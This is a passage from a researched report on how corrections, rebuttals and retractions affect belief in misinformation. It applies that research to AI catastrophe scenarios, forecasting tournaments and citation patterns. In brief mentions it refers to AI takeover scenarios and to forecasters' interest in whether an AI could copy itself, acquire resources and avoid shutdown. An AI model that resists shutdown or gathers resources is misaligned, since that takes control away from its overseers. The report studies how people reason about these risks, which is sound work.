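*Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) combined 52 sets of results from 6,878 people. Corrections had a large effect, with *d* between 1.14 and 1.33, but the misinformation still had an effect of 0.75 to 1.06 afterwards. *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019; in print 2020) combined 32 studies of 6,527 people and found a much smaller remaining effect. Its *r* of –0.05, which corresponds to a *d* of about 0.1, was barely distinguishable from zero. Both teams concluded that corrections reduce the influence of misinformation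 without eliminating it. Their estimates of what remains, known as the continued influence effect, differ by a factor of seven or more.

Corrections also work better on claims that experimenters have made up than on real-world ones. Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to unring the bell*, found an average *r* of 0.35 across 65 sets of results, but 0.48 for invented misinformation and 0.14 for real-world misinformation. The last two figures correspond to a *d* of about 1.1 and 0.3. *Fact-Checking* (2020), a meta-analysis of political fact-checks, found a similar *d* of 0.29. A famous AI scenario is more like a political claim than an invented warehouse fire, since many readers have known it for years and have opinions about it.

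Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections work better when they come from the source of the misinformation, as Hamilton's did, and worse when that source was credible, when people had encountered the claim many times, or when the correction came late. Correcting the tank detector story involved all three disadvantages, because Army researchers and well-known academics featured in its history, people told it for decades, and the thorough debunking came long after it had spread.

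A dispute about scientific misinformation shows how easily such averages mislead. Chan and Albarracin (2023) wrote in *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation* that attempts to debunk such misinformation were, on average, not successful. After they fixed some coding errors, their estimate was a *d* of 0.11, not significantly different from zero. Simmons (2025) explained in *Meaningless Means #4*, a post on the statistics blog Data Colada, that Chan and Albarracin had averaged two different things.

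Suppose people rate their belief in a false claim at 20 out of 100 before they see any evidence, 60 after reading fake evidence, and 40 after a correction. The correction has removed 20 of the 40 points that the fake evidence added. Chan and Albarracin counted the remaining 20 points as negative and averaged them with the 20 points removed, which gives zero. A score of zero therefore means that the correction undid half the effect of the fake evidence. Simmons compared this to a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. It would be wrong to average the five pounds lost with the five not lost and conclude that the diet had no effect.

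Simmons separated the two effects and estimated 0.48 for the reduction in belief after a correction and 0.39 for the persistence of false beliefs, but he advised readers not to cite either number because the studies differed so much. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues made the same objection in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025), which appeared in the same journal as the original paper. Of 52 papers, they counted 18 that had cited the original as evidence that corrections fail.

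Chan and Albarracin (2025) replied that they had never suggested corrections had no effect. They put the effect of corrections alone at 0.39 and agreed with only six of the 18 classifications. They defended the averaging partly because only 28% of the experiments had measured both effects. They also saw signs of publication bias in both literatures. Researchers who study corrections seemed to leave failures unpublished, while those who study persistence seemed to leave weak persistence unpublished, and combining the two made the biases cancel. That is a good reason to be wary of the separate averages, but a correction that half succeeds still shouldn't be counted as a failure.

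### The rise and fall of the backfire effect

For years, many people believed that correcting a false claim could strengthen belief in it. In a 2010 article, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler described five experiments in which undergraduates read mock news articles where a politician made a dubious claim, for instance about the war in Iraq. Some of the articles included a correction. In two of the experiments, they reported, the correction strengthened belief among students whose politics inclined them towards the claim, which they called a *backfire effect*.

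Other researchers mostly failed to replicate the backfire effect. Wood and Porter (2017), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested more than 10,100 people on 52 issues, choosing polarised ones where a backfire seemed most likely, and found none. Nyhan and Reifler then worked with them on a further study and saw no backfire either. Nyhan (2021), in *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, called such effects "extremely rare in practice" and described how journalists and researchers had exaggerated the original result. By the standards this report applies to scenarios, this is a well-documented revision, in which Nyhan kept the data and publicly narrowed the lesson drawn from it.

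Unreliable measurement probably produced some of the apparent backfires. Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, asked people to rate 21 false claims twice, three weeks apart, and showed some of them corrections after the first rating. None of the claims backfired more among those who read corrections than among those who did not. The claims that seemed to backfire most often were those that uncorrected participants rated least consistently. If someone's rating varies between 4 and 6 by chance, it will sometimes rise after a correction, and a researcher without a comparison group may think the correction caused the rise.

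A related worry was that a correction makes the false claim more familiar by repeating it. The evidence for this was also thin, and the most cited source was an unpublished experiment with a vaccine leaflet. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* tracked readers' eye movements and found that an explicit reminder of the original claim made the correction more effective. A critic who describes the molecular machines in order to dispute them probably does no harm.

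The larger problem is that corrections wear off. After Barack Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans accepted that he was born in the United States. By 2012, acceptance had fallen back to its earlier level, even though the evidence was unusually conclusive. Nyhan attributes such reversals partly to politicians and media outlets that keep repeating the false claim, and partly to corrections not reaching the people who need them. Before the 2016 election, only 3% of people who read a fact-checked article from an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026), an study of corrections, found that simple reminders of a correction made its effect last significantly longer.

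### Why more detail can seem more likely

Corrections deal with a story after people have heard it. Another line of research asks why the story was convincing in the first place. In probability theory, adding a detail to a prediction can never make it more likely, because

P(*A* and *B*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*) ≤ P(*A*).

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) that people often judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone, an error they named the *conjunction fallacy*. In their most famous example, students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination and had joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. When asked which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller active in the feminist movement, 85% chose the second. That cannot be more probable, because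 every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

Critics have argued that the question misleads people, who may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. Wording does affect how often people make the error. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students about men in a health survey, 65% committed the fallacy when asked for percentages, but only about 25% did when asked how many men out of a hundred.

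That objection doesn't apply to another of their experiments, which is closer to AI scenarios. At a forecasting conference in 1982, they asked 115 people, most of them professional analysts, to estimate the chance of one of two events in the following year. One group considered a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. The other considered a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could read the shorter one as excluding an invasion. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the two together. The invasion gave the analysts a reason for the break in relations, so the less likely event seemed more than three times as likely. Tversky and Kahneman thought this helped explain the appeal of scenarios and the false sense of insight they often give.

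In a 2008 chapter on biases in judging global risks, Yudkowsky retold the Poland experiment as a warning against detailed stories about the future. He and Soares later chose a slow, step-by-step rise for Sable because they thought readers would find a faster one less plausible. This isn't dishonest if the story is only an illustration. But extra steps that make a takeover easier to follow can also make readers think it more probable, even though each step is another place where the story could be wrong.

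### Imagining, explaining and reading fiction

People don't need to believe a story for it to affect their expectations. Before the 1976 presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then thought its imagined winner was more likely to win. In a 1977 experiment, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and colleagues had students read a psychiatric patient's case history and explain why the patient might later have done something such as commit suicide. The students then judged that event more likely, even if they had known from the start that the event was hypothetical.

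Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. In a 1985 study, Steven Sherman and colleagues asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. Students whose version had familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, thought they were more likely to catch it than students who had only read about the disease. Students who had to imagine an inflamed liver and a malfunctioning nervous system found this hard and thought they were less likely to catch it. A scenario with an obscure mechanism may therefore make a danger seem less likely. This fits the complaints on AI forums that nanotechnology put listeners off, though none of those users ran an experiment.

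People can keep believing something after the evidence for it is discredited if they have explained to themselves why it would be true. Craig Anderson, Mark Lepper and Lee Ross showed this in *Perseverance of Social Theories* (1980). They gave students two case studies suggesting either that risk-takers make better firefighters or that they make worse ones, then told them the case studies were fictitious. Students still tended to believe the relationship they had read about. Many had thought of reasons for it that did not depend on the case studies, such as that cautious people avoid mistakes or that bold people act quickly in a crisis. Anderson and colleagues concluded that producing these explanations helped sustain the belief. Across many experiments, Chan and colleagues also found that corrections were less effective, and misinformation persisted more, when people had come up with reasons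 to support it.

Readers also pick up facts from fiction. For *Learning Facts from Fiction* (2003), Elizabeth Marsh, Michelle Meade and Henry Roediger had students read short stories containing both true and false statements, then take a general knowledge test. They reported that students gave more of the false answers after reading them in a story, and often believed they had known them before the experiment. Marsh and Lisa Fazio later found that warning readers about errors in the stories didn't help, and that asking them to press a key whenever they noticed an error reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

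Marsh and her colleagues tested trivia rather than forecasts, but their results suggest that a scenario's premises could spread even among readers who know it is invented. Someone who finishes the Sable story may doubt that any such AI will exist but still come to believe that enzymes could build diamond, if the story mentions it in passing. Readers can use a label such as "this isn't a prediction" to decide how to treat the plot, but not to work out which claims about chemistry to doubt.

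Corrections told as stories worked no better than plain ones in three experiments that Ullrich Ecker, Lucy Butler and Anne Hamby ran in 2020 with 2,279 people. The experiments covered invented events, common false beliefs and controversial claims. The researchers kept the information in the two kinds of correction as similar as they could, and tested people either immediately or after two days. In a 2019 study of false beliefs about organic tobacco, however, Angeline Sangalang and colleagues found that stories with an emotional ending changed smokers' attitudes more than a simple correction. Ecker and his co-authors still treat a narrative as optional in their 2022 review. They consider the most important element of a correction to be a factual account that ideally explains what happened instead, and in the warehouse experiment a one-sentence message about petrol-soaked rags was enough.

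### Ten steps and ten paths

Critics can use the conjunction fallacy to argue against AI scenarios. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the whole scenario has only about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰). A reader who finds every step plausible may not notice how unlikely the full sequence is.

Defenders can reply with equally simple arithmetic. Suppose there are ten separate paths to catastrophe and each has only that 11% chance. The probability that at least one succeeds is

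1 − (1 − 0.11)¹⁰ ≈ 0.69,

or about 69%. Someone who considers the paths one at a time can correctly judge each of them improbable and still badly underestimate the total.

Both calculations assume independence, meaning that the outcome of one step or path doesn't change the probability of the others. Steps in a story often aren't independent. An AI that can break into one company's computers can probably break into the next. If the first step has an 80% chance, and each later step has a 95% chance once the earlier ones have happened, a ten-step story has a probability of 0.8 × 0.95⁹, or about 50%. Steps can also make later ones harder. An AI that starts a pandemic may alert people who would otherwise have left it running. The 80% assigned to each step therefore has to be its chance *given that all the earlier steps have happened*, and estimating the steps separately may make the total much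 too high or much too low.

For paths, the usual problem is that they share premises. Suppose all ten paths need a superintelligence with hostile goals, and there is a 20% chance that anyone builds one. If it exists, each path has a 55% chance of working, independently of the others. Each path still has an overall probability of 0.2 × 0.55, which is 11% as before. But the chance that at least one succeeds is now

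0.2 × (1 − 0.45¹⁰) ≈ 0.20.

Ten paths at 11% each can therefore add up to 69% or to 20%, depending on what they have in common. The numbers are invented, but they show why a critic and a defender can disagree about how much a rebuttal achieves. If a chemist refutes one of ten independent paths, the total falls only from 69% to about 65%. If the paths all depend on a hostile superintelligence, refuting one barely changes the 20%, but halving the chance that anyone builds such a machine halves the total. By this arithmetic, Barnett and colleagues chose the better target when they concentrated on the general argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* instead of the details of Sable's plan.

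Readers seem to overrate a single detailed story, as in the Poland experiment, and to neglect paths that nobody has described to them. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a chart of reasons why a car might fail to start. When the researchers removed several important causes from the chart, people raised their estimate for "all other problems" by much less than they should have. A person who knows only one AI scenario may therefore be too worried while they believe it and too relieved when someone refutes it.

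### Where the comparison breaks down

An experimenter who invents a warehouse fire knows that the closet was empty, but nobody has that kind of knowledge about a superintelligence. Philip Moriarty could report that his team never placed carbon atoms on diamond, which is a fact about the past. The nanotechnology scenario depends on a conditional claim about the future, that a machine far cleverer than his team could do what they could not. His report makes that claim less credible but doesn't settle it.

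This makes continued belief harder to interpret. A reader who accepts that diamondoid bacteria are implausible but remains just as worried about AI may still be relying on the bacteria without noticing, like the students who used the paint to explain the explosions. Or the worry may rest on other arguments that the rebuttal didn't address, such as the many-paths argument. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations with the standard questionnaire. A better test would give one group the general argument alone and another the same argument with the disputed scenario, then refute the scenario and check whether those who had read it remained more worried than those who had not.

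Most of the participants were also students or people recruited online, without special knowledge of fires or waterworks. Many readers of AI scenarios are similar, but engineers, chemists and forecasters also read the scenarios and argue about them. Their training may help them recognise a false premise. It may also help them think of reasons to keep it, and the meta-analysis of political fact-checks found that people's existing beliefs and knowledge weakened the effect of corrections. Being professionals did not protect the analysts at the forecasting conference from the conjunction fallacy, though probably few of them specialised in Soviet foreign policy.

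The experiments also covered much shorter periods than the stories have. Johnson and Seifert's students waited ten minutes between reading and answering, and Swire-Thompson's participants waited three weeks. The tank story circulated for decades, and people have repeated the paperclip story since 2003. Over such periods, people hear a story again from others who never saw the correction, and short experiments don't test the effect of that repetition.

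Finally, all these researchers measured what readers believe. An author, unlike a reader, has a reputation to protect, knows why the disputed detail is in the story, and may have a better example ready. The warehouse experiments help to explain why a scenario can keep influencing readers after its author retracts it, but Johnson and Seifert had no reason to study what would make an author retract a story.

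## Surveys and structured debates: do rebuttals change minds about AI risk?

Several groups have asked people how likely an AI catastrophe is, exposed them to arguments, and then asked again. People who already knew the subject barely changed their estimates, even after weeks of discussion. Newcomers changed theirs more, but whether their estimates rose or fell seems to have depended on how the arguments were presented.

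### A tournament that paid people to persuade

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Some of its 169 participants were experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The others were *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions about events up to two years away. Participants forecast the chance of various disasters, explained their reasoning to one another online, and could revise their forecasts. According to FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, they could earn bonuses by writing persuasive explanations and correctly predicting the others' forecasts.

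The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

The test was less thorough than its four-month length suggests. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One participant recalled that feedback often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning. Another said they had often changed their mind in conversation but could not remember doing so in a comment thread.

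The forecasts also predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released a month after the tournament ended, and both groups underestimated the progress that followed. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored this and 37 other predictions. The experts did better on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall, and people's accuracy was not clearly related to how likely they thought extinction was. The early results therefore give little reason to trust either side's forecasts for 2100.

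### Eight weeks with the other side

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the superforecasters had never heard the best arguments for AI risk. FRI tested this in April and May 2023 with an *adversarial collaboration*, a study in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, helped find the concerned participants, who were safety researchers and others who knew the field.

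Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that FRI paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week. It gave the sceptics background reading on AI risk and let them question specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views and looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their minds.

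The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that kept either the world's population below one million or its annual economic output below $1 trillion for at least a million years.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Median forecast, before and after | 0.10%, then 0.12% | 25%, then 20% |
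| Mean forecast, before and after | 0.54%, then 0.46% | 28.4%, then 23.8% |
| Lowest and highest forecast at the end | 0.0001% and 2% | 2.4% and 55% |
| Raised their forecast | 5, and one who corrected a typing error | 0 |
| Lowered their forecast | 4 | 6 |

The sceptics' median forecast rose slightly while their mean fell, so the group did not clearly move towards the other side. The concerned group became less worried, but three of the six members who lowered their forecasts said this was because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arose, one had come to think that an AI takeover might stop short of an existential catastrophe, and one gave no reason. At most these three could have been responding to the sceptics. At the end, the most worried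 sceptic still gave a lower figure than the least worried member of the concerned group.

### What they still disagreed about

In a final survey, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and each group described the other's position much as the other group did. The sceptics argued that extinction would require many separate things to go wrong, that killing everyone is very hard, and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. A concerned participant whom FRI calls Yael countered the first argument with "Non-extinction looks conjunctive", meaning that survival also requires many things to go right.

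Some of the answers were about scenarios. Pascal, another concerned participant, said the sceptics thought that a story of how a catastrophe could happen "is not a good basis for a probabilistic forecast". Yael thought one of the sceptics' best points was that there is no very concrete story in which everybody dies. If both are right, sceptics will object to a vague story and also discount a detailed one.

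The sceptics doubted that an AI could kill every last person, so Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a less extreme outcome, in which AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years. The sceptics' median was 1%, ten times their figure for an existential catastrophe, while the concerned group's was 32%. The premise clearly mattered to the sceptics, but setting it aside left a very large gap between the two groups.

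Much of the remaining disagreement was about speed. Both groups thought it very likely (90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned) that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant areas. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans in 2045 as the main force shaping the future, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. Their estimates of the chance that AI would severely harm humanity over the next thousand years were close, at 40% for the concerned and 30% for the sceptics.

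For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) and the participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The one that would do most to bring the two sides together was whether METR or a similar group would find, by 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. FRI calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, on average. Another highly informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds.

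### Newcomers

People who have not thought much about AI risk change their minds more easily. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared the answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power if companies went largely unimpeded.

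The audience's average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9% after the talk. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. But the study had no comparison group, and one of the researchers was himself trying to persuade the audience. The people who chose to attend were also unusual, since 93% of them already agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

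Counterarguments seemed to have more effect in a set of informal polls of the American public. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by the research group AI Impacts, describes showing each of about 570 people one of eleven arguments and asking for their estimate of the risk before and after. In the first poll, each argument came with a list of counterarguments. Of the 40 people whose answers AI Impacts reports, 21 lowered their estimate, seven raised it and 12 kept it the same. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 80 polls. In the main poll, which left out the counterarguments, 20% of people raised their estimate and 15% lowered it, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

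There are reasons to be cautious about both results. AI Impacts did not randomly assign people to see the counterarguments. One of its eleven arguments was also a dummy, about AI contributing to music production, and people found it more compelling than most of the real ones. How researchers ask for a probability can also affect the answer far more than any argument. In a public survey connected with FRI's tournament, people's estimates of the probability of extinction were about a million times lower when they answered in odds instead of percentages.

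No published experiment appears to have shown people a specific catastrophe scenario, such as the molecular machines or Sable's escape, and then a rebuttal of its premises. The AI Impacts poll seems to come closest, but it used general arguments instead of stories. One argument, in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, is that people will build capable agents without knowing how to give them goals compatible with human welfare. A counterargument is that it's unclear whether AIs will tend to have bad goals. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a LessWrong post, reports an experiment that used a story about a Chinese breakthrough in AI, but it had only 42 participants and asked them about cooperation between the United States and China.

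### Familiar arguments and worried experts

If newcomers become more worried when they hear the arguments, sceptical experts may not have heard them. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, about a tenth of those invited. Most worked in universities, and 9% were safety researchers. While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Instrumental convergence is one of the premises behind the paperclip maximizer. Field's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

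Experts who knew the standard ideas tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with *scalable oversight*, the study of how people could supervise AIs more capable than themselves, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement.

The evidence that learning about AI risk makes people more concerned is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so each accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Causation may also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. At Harvard, familiar and unfamiliar attendees began with similar estimates, but the more familiar ones were less worried by the end of the evening. FRI's sceptics spent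 a median of 80 hours on the subject without becoming much more concerned.

Field also ran a small experiment in which each expert read one of four texts, assigned at random. One was from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of rapid AI progress in the near future. Another was a news article that mentioned neither superhuman AI nor extinction. None of the texts clearly changed the experts' views. But only 87 experts reached this part of the survey, about 22 per text, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect. Some readers offered their own rebuttals. One complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another objected to extending a trend on a graph into the future.

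### Do catastrophe stories crowd out present harms?

Critics sometimes want catastrophe scenarios withdrawn, whatever their premises, because they think the stories distract people from harm that AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits, while a comparison group read none.

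The headlines about human extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this effect did not appear in the third and largest experiment. People thought present harms were more likely than a catastrophe, whatever they read.

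This is good evidence against one version of the complaint, that catastrophe stories make readers care less about other problems. But Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions right after participants read a few headlines. Critics also worry about how governments and funders divide their attention, which a survey of readers cannot measure.

Campaigners may have reasons other than rebuttals to drop extinction stories. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that such stories have failed to produce lasting public action. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. Several of the researchers work for campaign or policy groups, so they were looking for messages that mobilise people, which need not be the most accurate ones. If campaigners follow this advice, extinction scenarios could become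 rarer without anyone having conceded that a premise was wrong.

### Why the forecasters hardly moved

Karger and colleagues suspect that participants were somewhat stubborn. They write that the tournament's result would be puzzling if participants had weighed each piece of evidence impartially, but less so if they were looking for confirmation of their views on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. Misjudging other people's opinions doesn't show that they ignored good arguments, though.

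People who argue about AI may not be unusually stubborn. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a study of scholars who had worked with their opponents, about 34% reported a change of belief on one side or the other, 24% reported none, and 41% gave more complicated answers, such as that each theory had evolved a bit.

Another explanation is that the participants had already heard the arguments and taken them into account. FRI chose its sceptics from people who still put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament, which excluded anyone whom that discussion had persuaded. The concerned participants included safety researchers, who probably knew the usual objections. The Harvard survey also fits this explanation, since the newcomers changed their views the most.

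Simple arithmetic also limits how much a sceptic can expect to change. A consistent forecaster's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Let *q* be the chance that new evidence will raise a sceptic's estimate from 0.1% to at least 1%. Then

0.1% ≥ *q* × 1%,

so *q* can be no more than 10%. A sceptic who expected to be persuaded would already have a higher number.

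The remaining possibility is that people's conclusions never depended on the examples that critics dispute. FRI's question about 60% of humanity gives this some support, because the two sides remained far apart even when nobody had to explain how an AI would kill the last survivors. But that question changed only the outcome being forecast, so it didn't test whether a different story about how AI causes a catastrophe would change people's forecasts. FRI lists that as a subject for future research.

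Prior knowledge of the arguments probably explains most of what happened in the adversarial collaboration, but it is hard to distinguish from stubbornness when people are given only more arguments. New events are a better test, because they should still move someone who has merely heard the arguments before. Three of the concerned forecasters did respond to events in 2023, when governments began to take AI risk seriously, and the *AI 2027* team has moved its dates both later and earlier as AI progress fell short of or exceeded its expectations. The sceptics in FRI's study said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would move them more than theory. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was such a demonstration, so FRI could learn a lot by asking the same 11 people again.

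## What citation records show about refuted claims

The forecasters in the persuasion studies knew that researchers were checking whether they changed their minds. Scholars citing a disputed paper rarely think about being studied, so their citations are a more natural record of a rebuttal's effect. Researchers in bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications and citations, have tracked refuted claims in fisheries science, psychology, economics and medicine. They have mostly found that rebuttals and failed replications have little effect on how often people cite the original, but that a formal retraction has a large effect.

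### Seven fisheries papers

*Do rebuttals affect future science?* (Banobi, Branch and Hilborn, 2011) examined seven papers from *Science* and *Nature* that other scientists had rebutted in print. According to F1000's *Rebut this–nobody will take any notice*, later authors had cited the seven papers 2,982 times and their 24 rebuttals 323 times. The originals averaged 17 times as many citations per paper per year as the rebuttals.

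Banobi and colleagues also scored how citing authors treated the originals, with five for whole-hearted support and three for neutrality. Authors who cited only the original generally accepted it without question. The few who also cited a rebuttal were neutral on average, scoring about three. Of the papers that cited a rebuttal, 8% presented it as support for the paper it attacked. The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, reports that only 5% of the nearly 3,000 citations were critical. Support did not fade over time, although Banobi and colleagues had expected it to, and none of the seven papers lost citations after the rebuttals appeared.

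One reason for caution is that Hilborn and Branch had themselves written rebuttals of one of the seven papers, so they weren't neutral judges of who was right. A reader of the blog raised a weaker objection, that scientists in some fields stop citing a discredited paper and so never appear in a sample of citing papers. If many had done so, citations of the originals should have fallen.

Rebuttals in other journals did better than those in *Science* and *Nature*. They were also longer, averaging 7.2 pages instead of 1.7, and probably reached more of the people working on the subject.

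### The end of seafood in 2048

The paper that Hilborn and Branch rebutted resembles an AI scenario that predicts catastrophe by a specific date. In 2006 Boris Worm and colleagues argued that the loss of marine species reduces the benefits people get from the oceans. They also extended a trend line to project that every species then being fished would have collapsed by 2048. The press release gave this projection its own subheading and figure, major news outlets repeated it, and ten rebuttals followed.

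In *Citation Patterns of a Controversial and High-Impact Paper*, Branch (2013) read 664 papers that cited Worm's paper and recorded what they cited it for. Only 11% mentioned the 2048 projection, while 40% mentioned the link between biodiversity and what the oceans provide. But the date came up about four times as often, relative to other words, as it had in the original paper. Branch took this as some evidence that the press release had influenced scientists as well as journalists.

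The 2048 projection was most popular with people who were unlikely to know about the dispute. It appeared in 28% of papers with a single author and 2% of those with ten or more. It was also more common in less prestigious journals and in fields far from fisheries, such as business, religion and nutrition. Worm and his co-authors cited their own paper in 55 later ones but mentioned 2048 in only one.

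Branch concluded that the more authors knew about the controversy, the less likely they were to repeat the projection. That fits the pattern, but he did not measure what anyone knew. Ecologists may have cited the paper for its main subject because they were working on that subject. Mentions of 2048 also became less common after the first years, which could mean that the rebuttals were spreading or that the projection was no longer news.

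Worm and Hilborn met for a radio interview, decided that a public fight helped nobody, and set up a joint project with about 20 other scientists. In 2009 they reported that 63% of the fisheries they assessed were still below the target level, but that fishing rates were now sustainable in seven of ten well-studied ecosystems. Banobi and colleagues considered this a reversal of the projection. A news report in 2010 nevertheless carried the headline "Fish stocks eaten to extinction by 2050". Someone checking whether the claim had been revised would therefore reach opposite conclusions from the scientists' later work and from the newspapers.

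### Failed replications

A replication repeats a study to see whether its result holds up, and it is a stronger challenge than most rebuttals because it adds new data. In *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues (2021) picked four cases in psychology where a much larger replication contradicted the original study.

One case was *ego depletion*, the idea that using self-control temporarily leaves a person with less of it. A classic 1998 experiment with 67 people found a very large effect (*d* = 2.05). In 2016, a team working at 23 sites tested 2,141 people and found a *d* of 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. Another case was *facial feedback*, the idea that moving your face into a smile makes things seem funnier. The original experiment had 92 participants, and a replication with 2,124 found almost no effect.

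Hardwicke and colleagues read 604 papers that cited the original studies. Of the papers citing the classic ego depletion experiment, 79% cited it favourably before the replication and 77% did afterwards. For facial feedback, the share of favourable citations fell from 88% to 78%, and the share of unfavourable ones rose from 0% to 7%. By 2019, only 18% of the papers citing the classic ego depletion experiment also cited the replication, compared with 41% for facial feedback.

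The one exception was a newer, little-known ego depletion study on which the 2016 team had based its procedure. It had 36 citations in total, while the classic had 1,974. More than 88% of the papers citing the lesser-known study also cited the replication. Some researchers had probably found the study through the replication. But fame may also matter, because people who mention self-control in passing can cite a classic, whereas those who cite an obscure procedure are usually working on the topic and following the arguments about it.

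Of the 60 papers that cited both studies and still treated the original favourably, 31 included arguments for it. Across all the papers, Hardwicke and colleagues found 58 counterarguments. In 45 of these, the citing authors argued that the replication differed from the original in some way that mattered. In 11 they pointed to other evidence, and in two they questioned the replicators' skill. Most of the 45 papers with counterarguments were by people with no obvious tie to the original work. Three had one of the original authors on them, and nine had a past collaborator.

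Studies of larger samples found similar results. Paul von Hippel's *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (2022) followed 98 articles that other psychologists had tried to replicate as part of one project. A failed replication reduced citations by 5% to 9% compared with a successful one, which was not statistically significant, and fewer than 3% of the citing articles mentioned the replication. Schafmeister's *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns* (2021) examined 95 replications from the same project and also found little change. However, the project reported about a hundred replications in a single paper, so someone looking up one of the original articles could easily have missed a failed replication.

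*Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (2023) covers 228 papers that failed to replicate and estimates an average citation loss of 14%, growing over time. Most citations remain under this estimate, as in the results above, and the apparent contradiction between the two is mostly about statistical significance. A true loss of about 10% would be compatible with both findings, since a sample of 98 articles may be too small to tell such a loss from none.

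### Why raw counts mislead

A paper's citations usually rise for a few years and then fall, whether or not anyone refutes it. They also change as its field grows or shrinks. To measure the effect of a rebuttal, researchers need to estimate how many citations the paper would have received without one. They usually do this with *matched controls*, papers of the same age and type that nobody has refuted.

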